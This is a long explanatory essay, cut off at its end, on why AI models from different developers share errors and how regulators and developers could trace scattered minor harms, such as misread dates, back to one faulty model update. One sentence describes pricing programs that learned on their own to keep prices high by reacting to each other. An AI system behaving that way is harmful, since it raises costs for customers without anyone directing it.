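Different AI models often make the same mistakes, which can weaken the precaution of using models from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% for random guesses. On the first leaderboard it was 42%, against 13%.

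Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between them.

These percentages are not values of r, because they include only questions that both models got wrong. Two models could make the same mistake every time they both failed and still rarely fail together. Later studies measured the correlation itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39.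 Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

9 / [1 + (9 − 1) × 0.39] = 2.2

The term in square brackets also inflates the variance. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Other results vary widely with the task and the models:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers when they judged which of two answers was better. Between leading models and openly available ones it was only 0.07.
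- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of models that performed worse.

Even a reliable correlation isn't enough to determine how bad the worst cases are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Chen also proved that groups of models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but still differ in how often they all fail together. The table of bad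 days shows the same thing for a single model.

Seventeen problems is a small number, and some shared errors may come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributed this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

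Using a second model to check the first may therefore help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models, inferring from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Voting doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

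These correlations can't be used directly in the variance formula for the date example, because they compare different models answering the same question, and the formula needs the correlation between thousands of different tasks done by one model. They do give an idea of how well a backup model would work. A backup from another developer would probably do better against a faulty update than these studies suggest, because the misread dates come from one developer's mistake, and another developer's model has no particular reason to share it. The studies mostly measure mistakes that models picked up in training, which a backup is more likely to share.

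Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% who would have got none if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were no doubt poor candidates. When the simulation let firms keep making offers until they had filled their posts, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people get shut out everywhere.

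### Four patterns of failure

A shared model is only one reason failures might coincide. In an appendix, Gomez and colleagues sort groups of AI agents (systems that can act on their own) into four patterns, based on what links the agents' behaviour.

| Pattern | What links the failures | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | Each system |
| Common cause | Something they all depend on, such as a model or a data feed | The shared source |
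| Orchestrated | A person or system that directs them | Whoever or whatever gives the orders |
| Interacting | Their responses to each other | The rules and setting in which they interact |

The date errors have a common cause. A state-run disinformation campaign that uses several AI tools is an example of orchestration. Gomez and colleagues' example of interacting failures is pricing programs that learned to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without being told to and without communicating. Orchestration can overlap with the other patterns, since systems under one controller may also share a model.

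An incident can also change from one pattern to another. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a biased hiring algorithm. If one firm uses it, the bias affects that firm's decisions. If several firms use algorithms with shared data, the same applicants lose out across the job market. If the algorithms then start counting other firms' rejections against an applicant, the discrimination can continue even after someone fixes the original bias at the shared source.

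### Telling a common cause from mutual influence

Gomez and colleagues propose two measures to tell these patterns apart. Mutual information measures how much knowing one system's behaviour reduces uncertainty about another's. It is high whenever two systems behave alike, for whatever reason. Transfer entropy measures how much one system's past helps to predict what another does next, beyond what the second system's own past already reveals. In symbols, the transfer entropy from X to Y is commonly written

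I(Yt+1 ; Xt | Yt)

where I is mutual information, t is the time and the bar means "given".

Suppose a bank and a pharmacy each have a bad day half the time, at random. If they always have their bad days together, the mutual information between them is 1 bit, the most it can be for a yes-or-no outcome. Transfer entropy is zero, because yesterday's errors at the bank don't help predict today's at the pharmacy. High mutual information with low transfer entropy is the proposed sign of a common cause. If the pharmacy instead always has a bad day the day after the bank does, the same-day mutual information is zero and the transfer entropy from the bank is 1 bit, which would suggest that trouble at the bank is affecting the pharmacy.

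But a common cause can also act with a delay. If the bank installs the faulty update on Monday and the pharmacy on Tuesday, the bank's errors will predict the pharmacy's, although neither affects the other. Gomez and colleagues suggest also checking whether the link remains once the shared source is removed. In the date example, that means withdrawing the update, which anyone who suspected it would want to do anyway.

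They also suggest recording how the measures behave in quiet periods and treating anything above, say, the 99th percentile as a warning. Forty organisations have 1,560 possible directions of influence between them. If an analyst checked each one daily, about 16 would exceed that threshold every day by chance.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed method on AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues say that working out how a reading relates to actual harm would require simulations and real data, and they describe common-cause failures as "empirically under-studied" for AI. The analyst would also need error records from both the bank and the pharmacy.

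### Whether a shared model is easier to repair

People who favour a shared model can reply that a fault in it needs fixing only once. Engineers distinguish between the root cause of a failure and the coupling factor that exposes many units to it. In the date example, the root cause is the faulty date-reading and the coupling factor is the shared model. A repair to that model can reach all 40 organisations as quickly as the fault did. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues call common-cause failures the easiest of the four patterns to govern.

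A fault in a shared model can be found sooner, which is a strong argument for sharing one. Suppose the 40 organisations used separate software, and each had its own fault that caused 100 extra errors a day and took 30 days to find. The total would be 120,000 errors, the same as in the original example, and 40 teams would have to find 40 different bugs. With a shared model, complaints from all 40 organisations could reveal the fault much sooner. If the developer withdrew the update after five days, there would be only 20,000 extra errors.

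A shared model may also be more accurate, because its developer can spend more on it than 40 organisations could spend separately. If it halved the failure rate in the example with 10,000 daily uses, the average would fall from 10 failures a day to 5. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would still be about 22, compared with 3.2 for independent systems at the original failure rate. The shared model would suit anyone paying refunds over a year, because the total would be lower, but it would be much less suitable for a helpline that has to answer every call on the day it comes in.

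The quick repair depends on somebody bringing the complaints together. If each organisation investigates alone, the shared fault could easily last 30 days too. Withdrawing an update works only if the update caused the problem. If a new kind of form exposes an old weakness, every earlier version may misread that form too.

Even a perfect repair would only stop new errors. After five days, 20,000 people would still have the wrong date on a prescription, payment or benefit claim, and staff at all 40 organisations would have to find and correct the errors in the same week.

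## Tracing scattered reports to one model

Suppose the faulty update goes out on a Monday. By Wednesday a pharmacist has found a prescription dated a month late, and a bank has refunded its first penalty fee. Staff at the pharmacy and the bank would probably blame a typing mistake, and they couldn't easily find out that both errors came from the same model.

### Who knows what

Each party has part of the evidence.

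| Who | What they usually know | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or patient | The harm | That a model played any part |
| Deployer | The harm to its own customers | Whether other deployers have the same problem |
| Software supplier | Which model its product uses | What happens to the deployer's customers |
| Developer | When each version came out and who uses it | The harm |
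| Sector regulator | Complaints from one sector | Which model was involved |
| Incident database | Cases that reached the news | Nearly everything else |

Many pharmacies would never deal with the model's developer. They buy a pharmacy program from a software supplier that rents the model, and the supplier may be free to switch models without telling them. A pharmacist who wanted to report the fault might not be able to name the model.

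The developer has the best technical records. Its logs may contain every misread date along with the form it came from, but nobody there has a reason to compare the two until someone complains. Gomez and colleagues point out that these records are proprietary and don't reach public incident databases, which use incompatible formats and rely on media reports. Those reports are unlikely to cover a harm as small as a €50 penalty fee.

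*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single party can see every sign of harm. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services themselves, which engineers build monitors to catch. The share would probably be much higher for wrong dates, because the service keeps running normally while giving them.

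Regulators could help, but each sees only its own sector. A pharmacy regulator that noticed more late prescriptions would probably look for a cause in pharmacies, such as a shortage of staff. It would have no particular reason to ask the banking regulator about penalty fees.

### What a report needs to record

Six pieces of information would make the reports much easier to link. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that covers most of them, and asterisks appear to mark its required fields.

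| Field | What it would show in the date example | In the proposed template |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All 40 organisations use the same one | Required |
| Version | The errors rose with the update | Required |
| Date | The errors rose on the same day everywhere | Required, but "unknown" is an allowed answer |
| Deployer | The problem is not confined to one organisation | No separate field, though reporters give their own affiliation |
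| Task | The model was reading dates | Intended use required, actual use apparently optional |
| Type of failure | The model swapped the day and the month | Free text, apparently optional |

The last field may be the most useful for linking a late prescription to a penalty fee. If one person writes "wrong date" and another writes "customer charged in error", a search for either phrase will miss the other report. The template also gives each incident an ID, but that only connects a reporter's first report to later ones about the same incident, so it wouldn't link the bank's report to the pharmacy's.

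Existing templates differ in the information they collect. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. The 40 systems in the example could have 40 different database numbers, so the reports would look unrelated unless somebody also recorded the underlying model. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has proposed collecting more technical documents, including "model cards", which are developers' descriptions of their models. The OECD's framework puts more weight on how people were using the system.

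Better templates would help little with the date errors, because EU law wouldn't require anyone to report an ordinary late prescription. The customer who complains couldn't fill in most of the six fields anyway.

The deployer's software could automatically attach the model's name and version to every prescription or payment it processes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging the version along with the settings, inputs and outputs, and keeping a dated record of every change to the system. They also warn that detailed logs increase the risk to privacy, which is a serious concern when the inputs are prescriptions and benefit claims. Logging the version number would be a sensible place to start, because the number contains no information about a patient.

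### Three kinds of shared cause

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria under which an assessor gives a single grade to a cluster of related incidents. A new incident belongs to a cluster if it shares a root cause with a known incident or near miss that happened recently enough. Otherwise, the assessor grades it separately.

The time limit depends on the kind of cause.

| Cause | What the incidents share | Time limit | Example |
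|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model, dataset or other component | About 30 days | The faulty update |
| Contextual | A type of use or a group of people affected, across different systems | About 60 days | Several models misread forms that people fill in by hand |
| Capability | A behaviour that appears independently in different models | About 90 days | Models from several developers confuse the day and the month |

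The limits reflect how long each kind of pattern takes to show up. A broken component can cause failures everywhere within days. A weakness common to several developers' models may take months to notice, because the reports go to different companies.

According to Gomez and colleagues, a single developer can reliably check only for technical causes when a report first comes in. It knows which customers use its model and when it last changed something. It would need to know how its competitors' models were failing to find a capability cause, and to compare similar services built on different models to find a contextual one. They conclude that only a central body with data from many companies could identify either of these causes.

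In the date example, the developer could apply the rule as soon as it received a few reports that included the model version. The reports would all involve the same update and fall within 30 days, so the month's harms would count as one incident, and the developer would have one problem to fix.

The rule is hard to apply because it starts with the root cause, which is usually what the investigator is trying to find. When the first late prescription is reported, nobody knows what it has in common with a penalty fee. Someone would have to group the reports on a hunch, test whether they had the same cause, and split the group up if they didn't.

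The time limits, which Gomez and colleagues call "rolling" windows, are also ambiguous. If each error only has to fall within 30 days of another one, a fault that lasts a year forms a single cluster costing €73 million. If the cluster can include only the last 30 days, its cost never rises above €6 million, however long the fault lasts.

Some harm also appears long after the error that caused it. If the model misreads the renewal date on an annual insurance policy, the customer may not find out until the policy lapses months later. An assessor who groups cases by the date of the harm would leave this one out of the cluster. Grouping them by the date of the error would include it, provided someone had recorded that date.

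Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents in a Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, and the rule has no provision for reopening a window when new evidence turns up. A central database of developers' reports would not have revealed the connection, because three of the campaign's four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems.

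### Whether one fix would stop both

Another way to group failures is by what would prevent them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts two failures as the same kind if one concrete fix would detect or prevent both, and as different kinds if the fix for one would let the other through.

The fix has to name a particular check or barrier, so "be more careful" doesn't qualify. Two engineers working from the description should build much the same thing, and it must be possible to tell whether somebody has applied the fix.

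This test works well on the date errors. Withdrawing the update would stop the late prescriptions, the penalty fees and the rejected forms, so they belong in one group even though they are different kinds of harm. The 1,000 errors a day that the model was already making would continue, so they don't belong in that group.

But the answer depends on which fix the investigator has in mind. Requiring people to write the month as a word on every form, for example, would also prevent some of the old errors and similar ones by other developers' models. Grouping reports by that fix would produce a larger group, with a capability cause instead of a technical one. Both groupings are correct, but the developer needs to know about the update, and whoever designs the benefit form needs to know that numerical dates are risky.

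Li and colleagues used the test to sort failures by AI coding agents. They started with 5,001 real sessions, of which 1,033 had low success scores. A language model looked for a concrete failure in each of those and described it, and software grouped similar descriptions together. This produced 538 kinds of failure, with fewer than two sessions per kind on average. A test this strict may leave very few clusters to investigate. Li and colleagues used the groups to try out a statistical method for testing AI systems before release, so the study is not evidence that the groups match the real causes.

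An investigator can also test the suspicion with an experiment. The developer could withdraw the update at four of the 40 organisations for a day and check a sample of their dates by hand. If the update is causing the errors, errors at those four should fall from about 500 a day to about 100, while errors at the other 36 should stay about the same. This would be much better evidence than a similarity between two complaints, and it would do no harm if the suspicion were wrong.

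### Matching the text of reports

Software can already find reports about the same event. The AI Incident Database often receives several news stories about one incident, and its editors match them by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested ways to automate this matching on 3,805 reports about 815 incidents.

The system converts each text and every known incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the incidents by how similar their lists are to the text's, and an editor can choose from the top few.

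| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Matching words, using title and description | 58.4% |
| Matching meaning, using the title only | 77.2% |
| Matching meaning, using title and description | 98.2% |

Long descriptions were no better than short ones, which is encouraging for anyone working with brief complaints. In a separate test, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in the order they had arrived. Accuracy rose from 92.1% with the smallest set to 95.3% with the largest, but dipped to 88.3% in between.

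These figures measure how well the software recognises the same event, which is easier than recognising the same cause. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot punctures a can of bear repellent and Amazon workers in New Jersey end up in hospital. Two news stories about that will share unusual words. Reports of a late prescription and a penalty fee caused by the same update may share none, and the software would be more likely to match the late prescription with another that the update didn't cause. Russo and colleagues warn that their method may overlook causes that a report doesn't describe.

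The test also used only reports that belonged to a known incident. The first report of a new fault has no correct match, so somebody still has to notice that the top three suggestions are all wrong.

One remedy might be to rewrite the reports before comparing them. Li and colleagues had their language model describe each failure without naming the particular task or technology. If software reduced both complaints to "swapped the day and the month", they would match almost perfectly. But the software could do this only if each complaint included both the right date and the wrong one, and a complaint like "My tablets weren't ready" includes neither.

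### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

Tracing scattered reports to their cause can be hard even for a developer with all the technical records. In August and early September 2025, for example, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. The dates below come from *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, and from InfoQ (2025), a software news site that summarised Anthropic's later account.

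| Bug | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected how the model chose its next words | Haiku 3.5, among others | Almost two weeks from late August |

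The first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account. On 29 August, a change in how the company spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Anthropic runs Claude on several types of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates depending on which hardware handled the request. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Two people using the same model on the same afternoon could disagree about whether anything was wrong while both accurately describing the responses they got.

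Anthropic revised its account of which bugs affected which models as it learned more. On 9 September it listed two bugs, both fixed, and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it found that the second bug had also affected an older model, Opus 3. Its full account, published on 17 September, described three bugs, one of which had affected Opus 4.1.

Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it took so long to find the bugs. The company's routine tests had missed the decline in quality, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Removing those controls would be a poor solution, because they help keep strangers from reading users' chats. Anthropic said that detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs.

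The case shows a weakness in the six fields. All three bugs were in the infrastructure that runs the models, so knowing the correct model and version would not have separated good answers from bad ones. From 25 August to 2 September, two different bugs affected Sonnet 4 at once. Anyone who sorted complaints by model, version and date would have grouped complaints about both bugs together, and might have stopped looking after finding one bug.

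Anthropic's case is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that a developer can reliably check for technical causes. Anthropic had the logs, the servers and the engineers, yet the first bug lasted 30 days, as long as the window Gomez and colleagues suggest for technical causes. The date errors might be easier to trace, since a swapped day and month is a much clearer symptom than an answer that seems worse than usual.

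### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March, the company reduced how much the model reasons by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour away. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every step. The company fixed this on 10 April.
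- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The last repair came 47 days after the first change.

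The second change caused two kinds of complaint that seemed largely unrelated. Some users found the tool forgetful and repetitive, and others reached their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes that the same bug caused both, because clearing the reasoning also stopped the tool from reusing work it had stored. Sorting complaints by symptom would have separated them, but asking whether they shared a fix would have kept them together.

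Engineers struggled to reproduce this bug because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic writes that it could finally find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

Many users were less happy about how long it took. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. This matters for future investigations as well as customer relations, because people who think nobody believes them may stop sending reports.

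Two cases from one company can't show how often such investigations fail, and other developers may have had similar problems without reporting them publicly. Claude Code's users are also unusually good at reporting faults, because many are programmers who can describe a fault precisely and reproduce it on request. That would be much harder for someone whose tablets are late.

### A fingerprint for a model

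Public health investigators have dealt with a similar problem in food poisoning. People who eat from the same contaminated batch may fall ill in different towns and see different doctors, each of whom sees only one case. In 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill in the western United States and killed four children. Three years later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up PulseNet, a network of laboratories that links such cases.

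When a patient's sample contains a bacterium such as salmonella or listeria, a laboratory reads its genome and uploads the result to a shared database. Bacteria from the same source usually have nearly identical genomes, so a match suggests that two patients ate the same thing, even if they live a thousand miles apart and neither one's doctor knows about the other patient. Investigators then interview the patients to identify the food.

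PulseNet finds outbreaks even though it misses most cases, because the few it catches come with such precise information. The CDC has estimated that about 29 people are ill for every salmonella infection a laboratory confirms. Robert Scharff and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the network prevents about 270,000 illnesses a year. If 12 of the 120,000 date errors reached a database with an equally good fingerprint, they might be enough to trace the errors to one model.

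Old fingerprints are also useful. In 2015, inspectors in South Carolina found listeria in Blue Bell ice cream. Investigators searched the database for matching strains and eventually linked the company's products to ten illnesses in four states, some dating from 2010. A rule that ignored anything older than 90 days would have excluded the 2010 illnesses.

A model's answers contain no equivalent of a genome to identify their source, but a few other things could help trace them. The most promising is probably a request ID, a unique code for each task that a model performs. Anthropic and OpenAI already return one with each response to software that uses their models. The developer could use the code to look up which version and which server had handled a prescription, but only if the pharmacy had kept the code with the prescription and the developer had kept the matching record. That could have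 helped in the 2025 case, where the version number alone would not have.

The type of error can also help trace its cause. Swapping the day and the month gives a valid but different date on only 132 days of the year, because the day has to be 12 or lower and dates such as 5 May stay the same. If wrong dates fell evenly across the year, the chance that ten of them would all come from those 132 days would be about 1 in 26,000. A bank clerk with ten such complaints could therefore work out that days and months were being swapped. But a spreadsheet with American settings makes the same mistake, so the pattern identifies the type of failure and not the model.

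Investigators could also run the original form through the old and new versions to see which one misreads it. This test is simple and convincing when it works. It would have been less useful for the 2025 routing bug, because a repeated request might have gone to a healthy server.

Some developers add hidden marks, called watermarks, to what their models produce. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered tracing a model's output after it leaves the company. NVIDIA's policy describes watermarks for this purpose. Watermarks can work in images and long texts, but a date has only a few characters, which leaves almost no room for one.

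A match is also weaker evidence when the model is widely used. Two patients with the same rare strain of listeria probably have a common source. But if half of all pharmacies use the same model, it will have handled about half of all late prescriptions, including those that are late because a van broke down. To implicate the model, an investigator has to show that its share of the errors is larger than its share of the work.

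### The Post Office's Horizon system

A good fingerprint is of little use if the organisation that could look for a pattern doesn't want to find one. From 1999, the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

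The knowledge was divided much as in the date example. Subpostmasters saw the shortfalls in their own branches, while Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors that the subpostmasters couldn't see. The Post Office dealt with both groups but treated each shortfall as a problem with one person's accounts. Many subpostmasters told the public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, that the helpline had assured them nobody else was having trouble.

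Engineers could find a pattern when they searched for one. In 2015, Horizon recorded a single delivery of cash several times at a branch connected with Dalmellington in Scotland. Fujitsu then searched its records for the same fault and found 112 cases at 88 branches over the previous five years. Staff had corrected most of these cases one by one.

Subpostmasters, with help from journalists, made most of the connections between their cases. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and a group of 555 later took the Post Office to court. In December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times.

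Horizon's faults should have been easier to trace than the date errors, because every branch used the same system, everyone knew its name, and one organisation received all the complaints. But the Post Office had a strong reason to blame individuals, because admitting a common fault would have cast doubt on its accounts and its prosecutions. A bank has a similar but much weaker incentive. If it tells a customer that the wrong payment date was their own mistake, it saves €50 but loses a report that might have exposed the fault.

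Blaming Horizon for every shortfall would also have been a mistake, since people miscount cash and occasionally steal it. The fair approach would have been to check each branch's records against the known bugs while the evidence was fresh. By 2024 that was no longer practical for hundreds of old cases, so Parliament quashed the convictions as a group. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people.

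## Detecting a rise in minor harms

People usually start looking for a common fault when complaints rise, but complaints also vary from week to week without one. If a pharmacy regulator normally gets 20 complaints a week about late prescriptions and then gets 31, a model may have gone wrong, or the increase may be ordinary variation. The regulator needs a rule for telling the difference quickly.

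### Why counts mislead

The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use an AI product 10 million times a week, one use in 10,000 harms somebody, and 2% of the people harmed report it. That makes 20 reports a week. A rise in usage, the rate of harm, or the rate of reporting could increase the number to 30.

| What changed | Uses per week | Harms per 10,000 uses | Share reported | Harms per week | Reports per week |
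|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| More people use the product | 15 million | 1 | 2% | 1,500 | 30 |
| A newspaper writes about it | 10 million | 1 | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| An update makes it worse | 10 million | 1.5 | 2% | 1,500 | 30 |

Someone who sees only the 30 reports can't tell these cases apart. If the newspaper story prompted the extra reports, nothing has got worse. If more people are using the product, it is as safe for each user as before, but it harms 500 more people a week. That increase matters to a government adding up the harm, even though an engineer looking for a new fault can ignore it.

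*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* therefore estimates trends in harm and in use separately before judging where a problem is heading. It applies this method to chatbots and self-harm, and concludes that even today's patchy public data allow a meaningful analysis.

Abraham and colleagues point out that reporting delays and press coverage also distort the counts. If half of all complaints arrive a week late, a jump from 20 to 30 complaints a week looks like 25 in the first week. In their data on self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. Statisticians can estimate how many reports are still to come, but only if people keep reporting at roughly the usual speed.

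Press coverage can also lead to more coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study.

### Adding up small rises

A common way to spot an unusual week is to set a threshold three standard deviations above the average. If complaints arrive independently and average 20 a week, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.47, so the threshold is 33.4. This method is good at detecting a sudden jump but poor at detecting a modest rise that lasts.

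When a shared model develops a fault, a regulator who hears about every kind of late prescription could easily see only a modest rise in complaints. Suppose one complaint in eight is about an error by the model, and the rest are about other problems, such as staff shortages and lost paperwork. The update in the date example makes the model's errors five times as common. Complaints about the model would rise from 2.5 a week to 12.5, but the total would rise only from 20 to 30, which would still be below the line in most weeks.

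The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for this. Each week, the regulator takes the number of complaints, subtracts a reference value, and adds the result to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't build up credit that would hide a later rise. In symbols,

Ct = max(0, Ct−1 + Yt − k)

where C is the running total, Y is the number of complaints and k is the reference value. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the standard choice of k for an expected rate λ0 and a raised rate λ1:

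k = (λ1 − λ0) / (ln λ1 − ln λ0)

For a rise from 20 to 30 complaints a week, k is 10 / (ln 30 − ln 20), or about 24.7. A weekly count above k fits a rate of 30 better than a rate of 20, and the reverse is true below it.

| Week | Complaints | Complaints minus 24.7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | +6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 29 | +4.3 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 33 | +8.3 | 19.0 |

If the regulator sets the limit at 15, the alarm goes off in week 4, although no single week has had more than 33.4 complaints. The complaint counts for the last three weeks are about 2,200 times more likely at a rate of 30 complaints a week than at 20.

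### Where to set the limit

A lower limit finds real problems sooner and gives more false alarms. The figures below are approximate and assume that complaints arrive independently.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 9 months | 1.7 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 10 | 6 years | 2.6 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 15 | 40 years | 3.6 weeks |
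| Any week above 33.4 | 7 years | 3.9 weeks |

With a limit of 10, the CUSUM gives false alarms about as often as the three-standard-deviation line but detects the rise more than a week sooner. In the date example, a week's delay means another 28,000 errors.

The right limit depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. A false alarm every nine months is no great burden if somebody only has to check a hundred prescriptions by hand, but it would be if the developer had to withdraw an update from 40 organisations. A regulator could set two limits, a low one for checking and a higher one for acting.

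False alarms also increase with the number of teams monitoring. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a CUSUM that tracked reports from vets in the field, with a limit chosen to give one false alarm every 52 weeks. That seems reasonable for one team. If each of the 40 organisations in the date example did the same, together they would average nearly one false alarm a week, and a regulator who received them all would probably stop reading them.

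### When the baseline is wrong

The calculation treats the expected rate of 20 as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate it from past complaints. If the true rate is 22, a CUSUM with a limit of 15 will give a false alarm about every three years instead of every 40. Use of AI products can grow quickly, and 10% growth would be enough to cause this error. The regulator could raise the expected rate as use grows, but would need usage figures from the developer or the pharmacies.

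Complaints may also come in bunches, especially if they concern a shared model. When complaints arrive independently, the variance of their count is about equal to the average. In the two AI data sets that Abraham and colleagues studied, it was 12 to 14 times the average. If complaints about prescriptions were that uneven, roughly one ordinary week in six would exceed the limit of 33.4. Anyone setting a limit should first test it on several years of real complaints, if they have them.

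A language model that reads the complaints to decide whether something has changed may raise false alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a similar approach on programs that adjust a service's computing capacity. The researchers gave the language model GLM-5.2 summaries of ten normal days and of each new day, and asked whether the service had changed. For programs by OpenAI's Codex that later failed, it raised the alarm before anything had changed in 57% of cases, compared with 71% to 100% for programs by three other models. The researchers had turned off GLM-5.2's extended reasoning, so a better setup might do better.

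Daily checks are part of the problem because each one is another chance for a false alarm. A check with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of producing at least one in 30 days.

### Comparing shares of reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that stays reliable however often somebody checks it. It also avoids some of the problems with counts, because it looks at who is reporting. The analyst compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users, and flags the group if

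share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a number the analyst chooses.

Suppose a developer gives an update to 10% of its users, and the new version makes five times as many errors per user as the old one. For every 9 reports about the old version there will be 5 about the new one, so the new version gets 5 out of 14 reports, or 36%. If β is 2, the analyst needs evidence that the new version's share of reports is above 20%.

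One form of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will be about the new version. The odds are fair if exactly 20% of reports are about the new version. With the largest bet allowed, the gambler's money grows by 80% after a report about the new version and shrinks by 20% after any other report.

If the true share is 20% or less, the gambler has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching €10. An analyst can therefore check after every report, raise the alarm as soon as the gambler has €10, and still have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the true share is 36%, the money grows by about 7% per report and reaches €10 after about 35 reports.

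An analyst who tests 40 groups this way has 40 chances of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate by the number of groups, a method called a Bonferroni correction. Each gambler now has to reach €400, which takes about 90 reports. That is fewer than three times as many reports as before, although the standard is 40 times as strict. The real test adjusts the bet sizes as it goes and would probably take somewhat longer.

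### The vaccine reports

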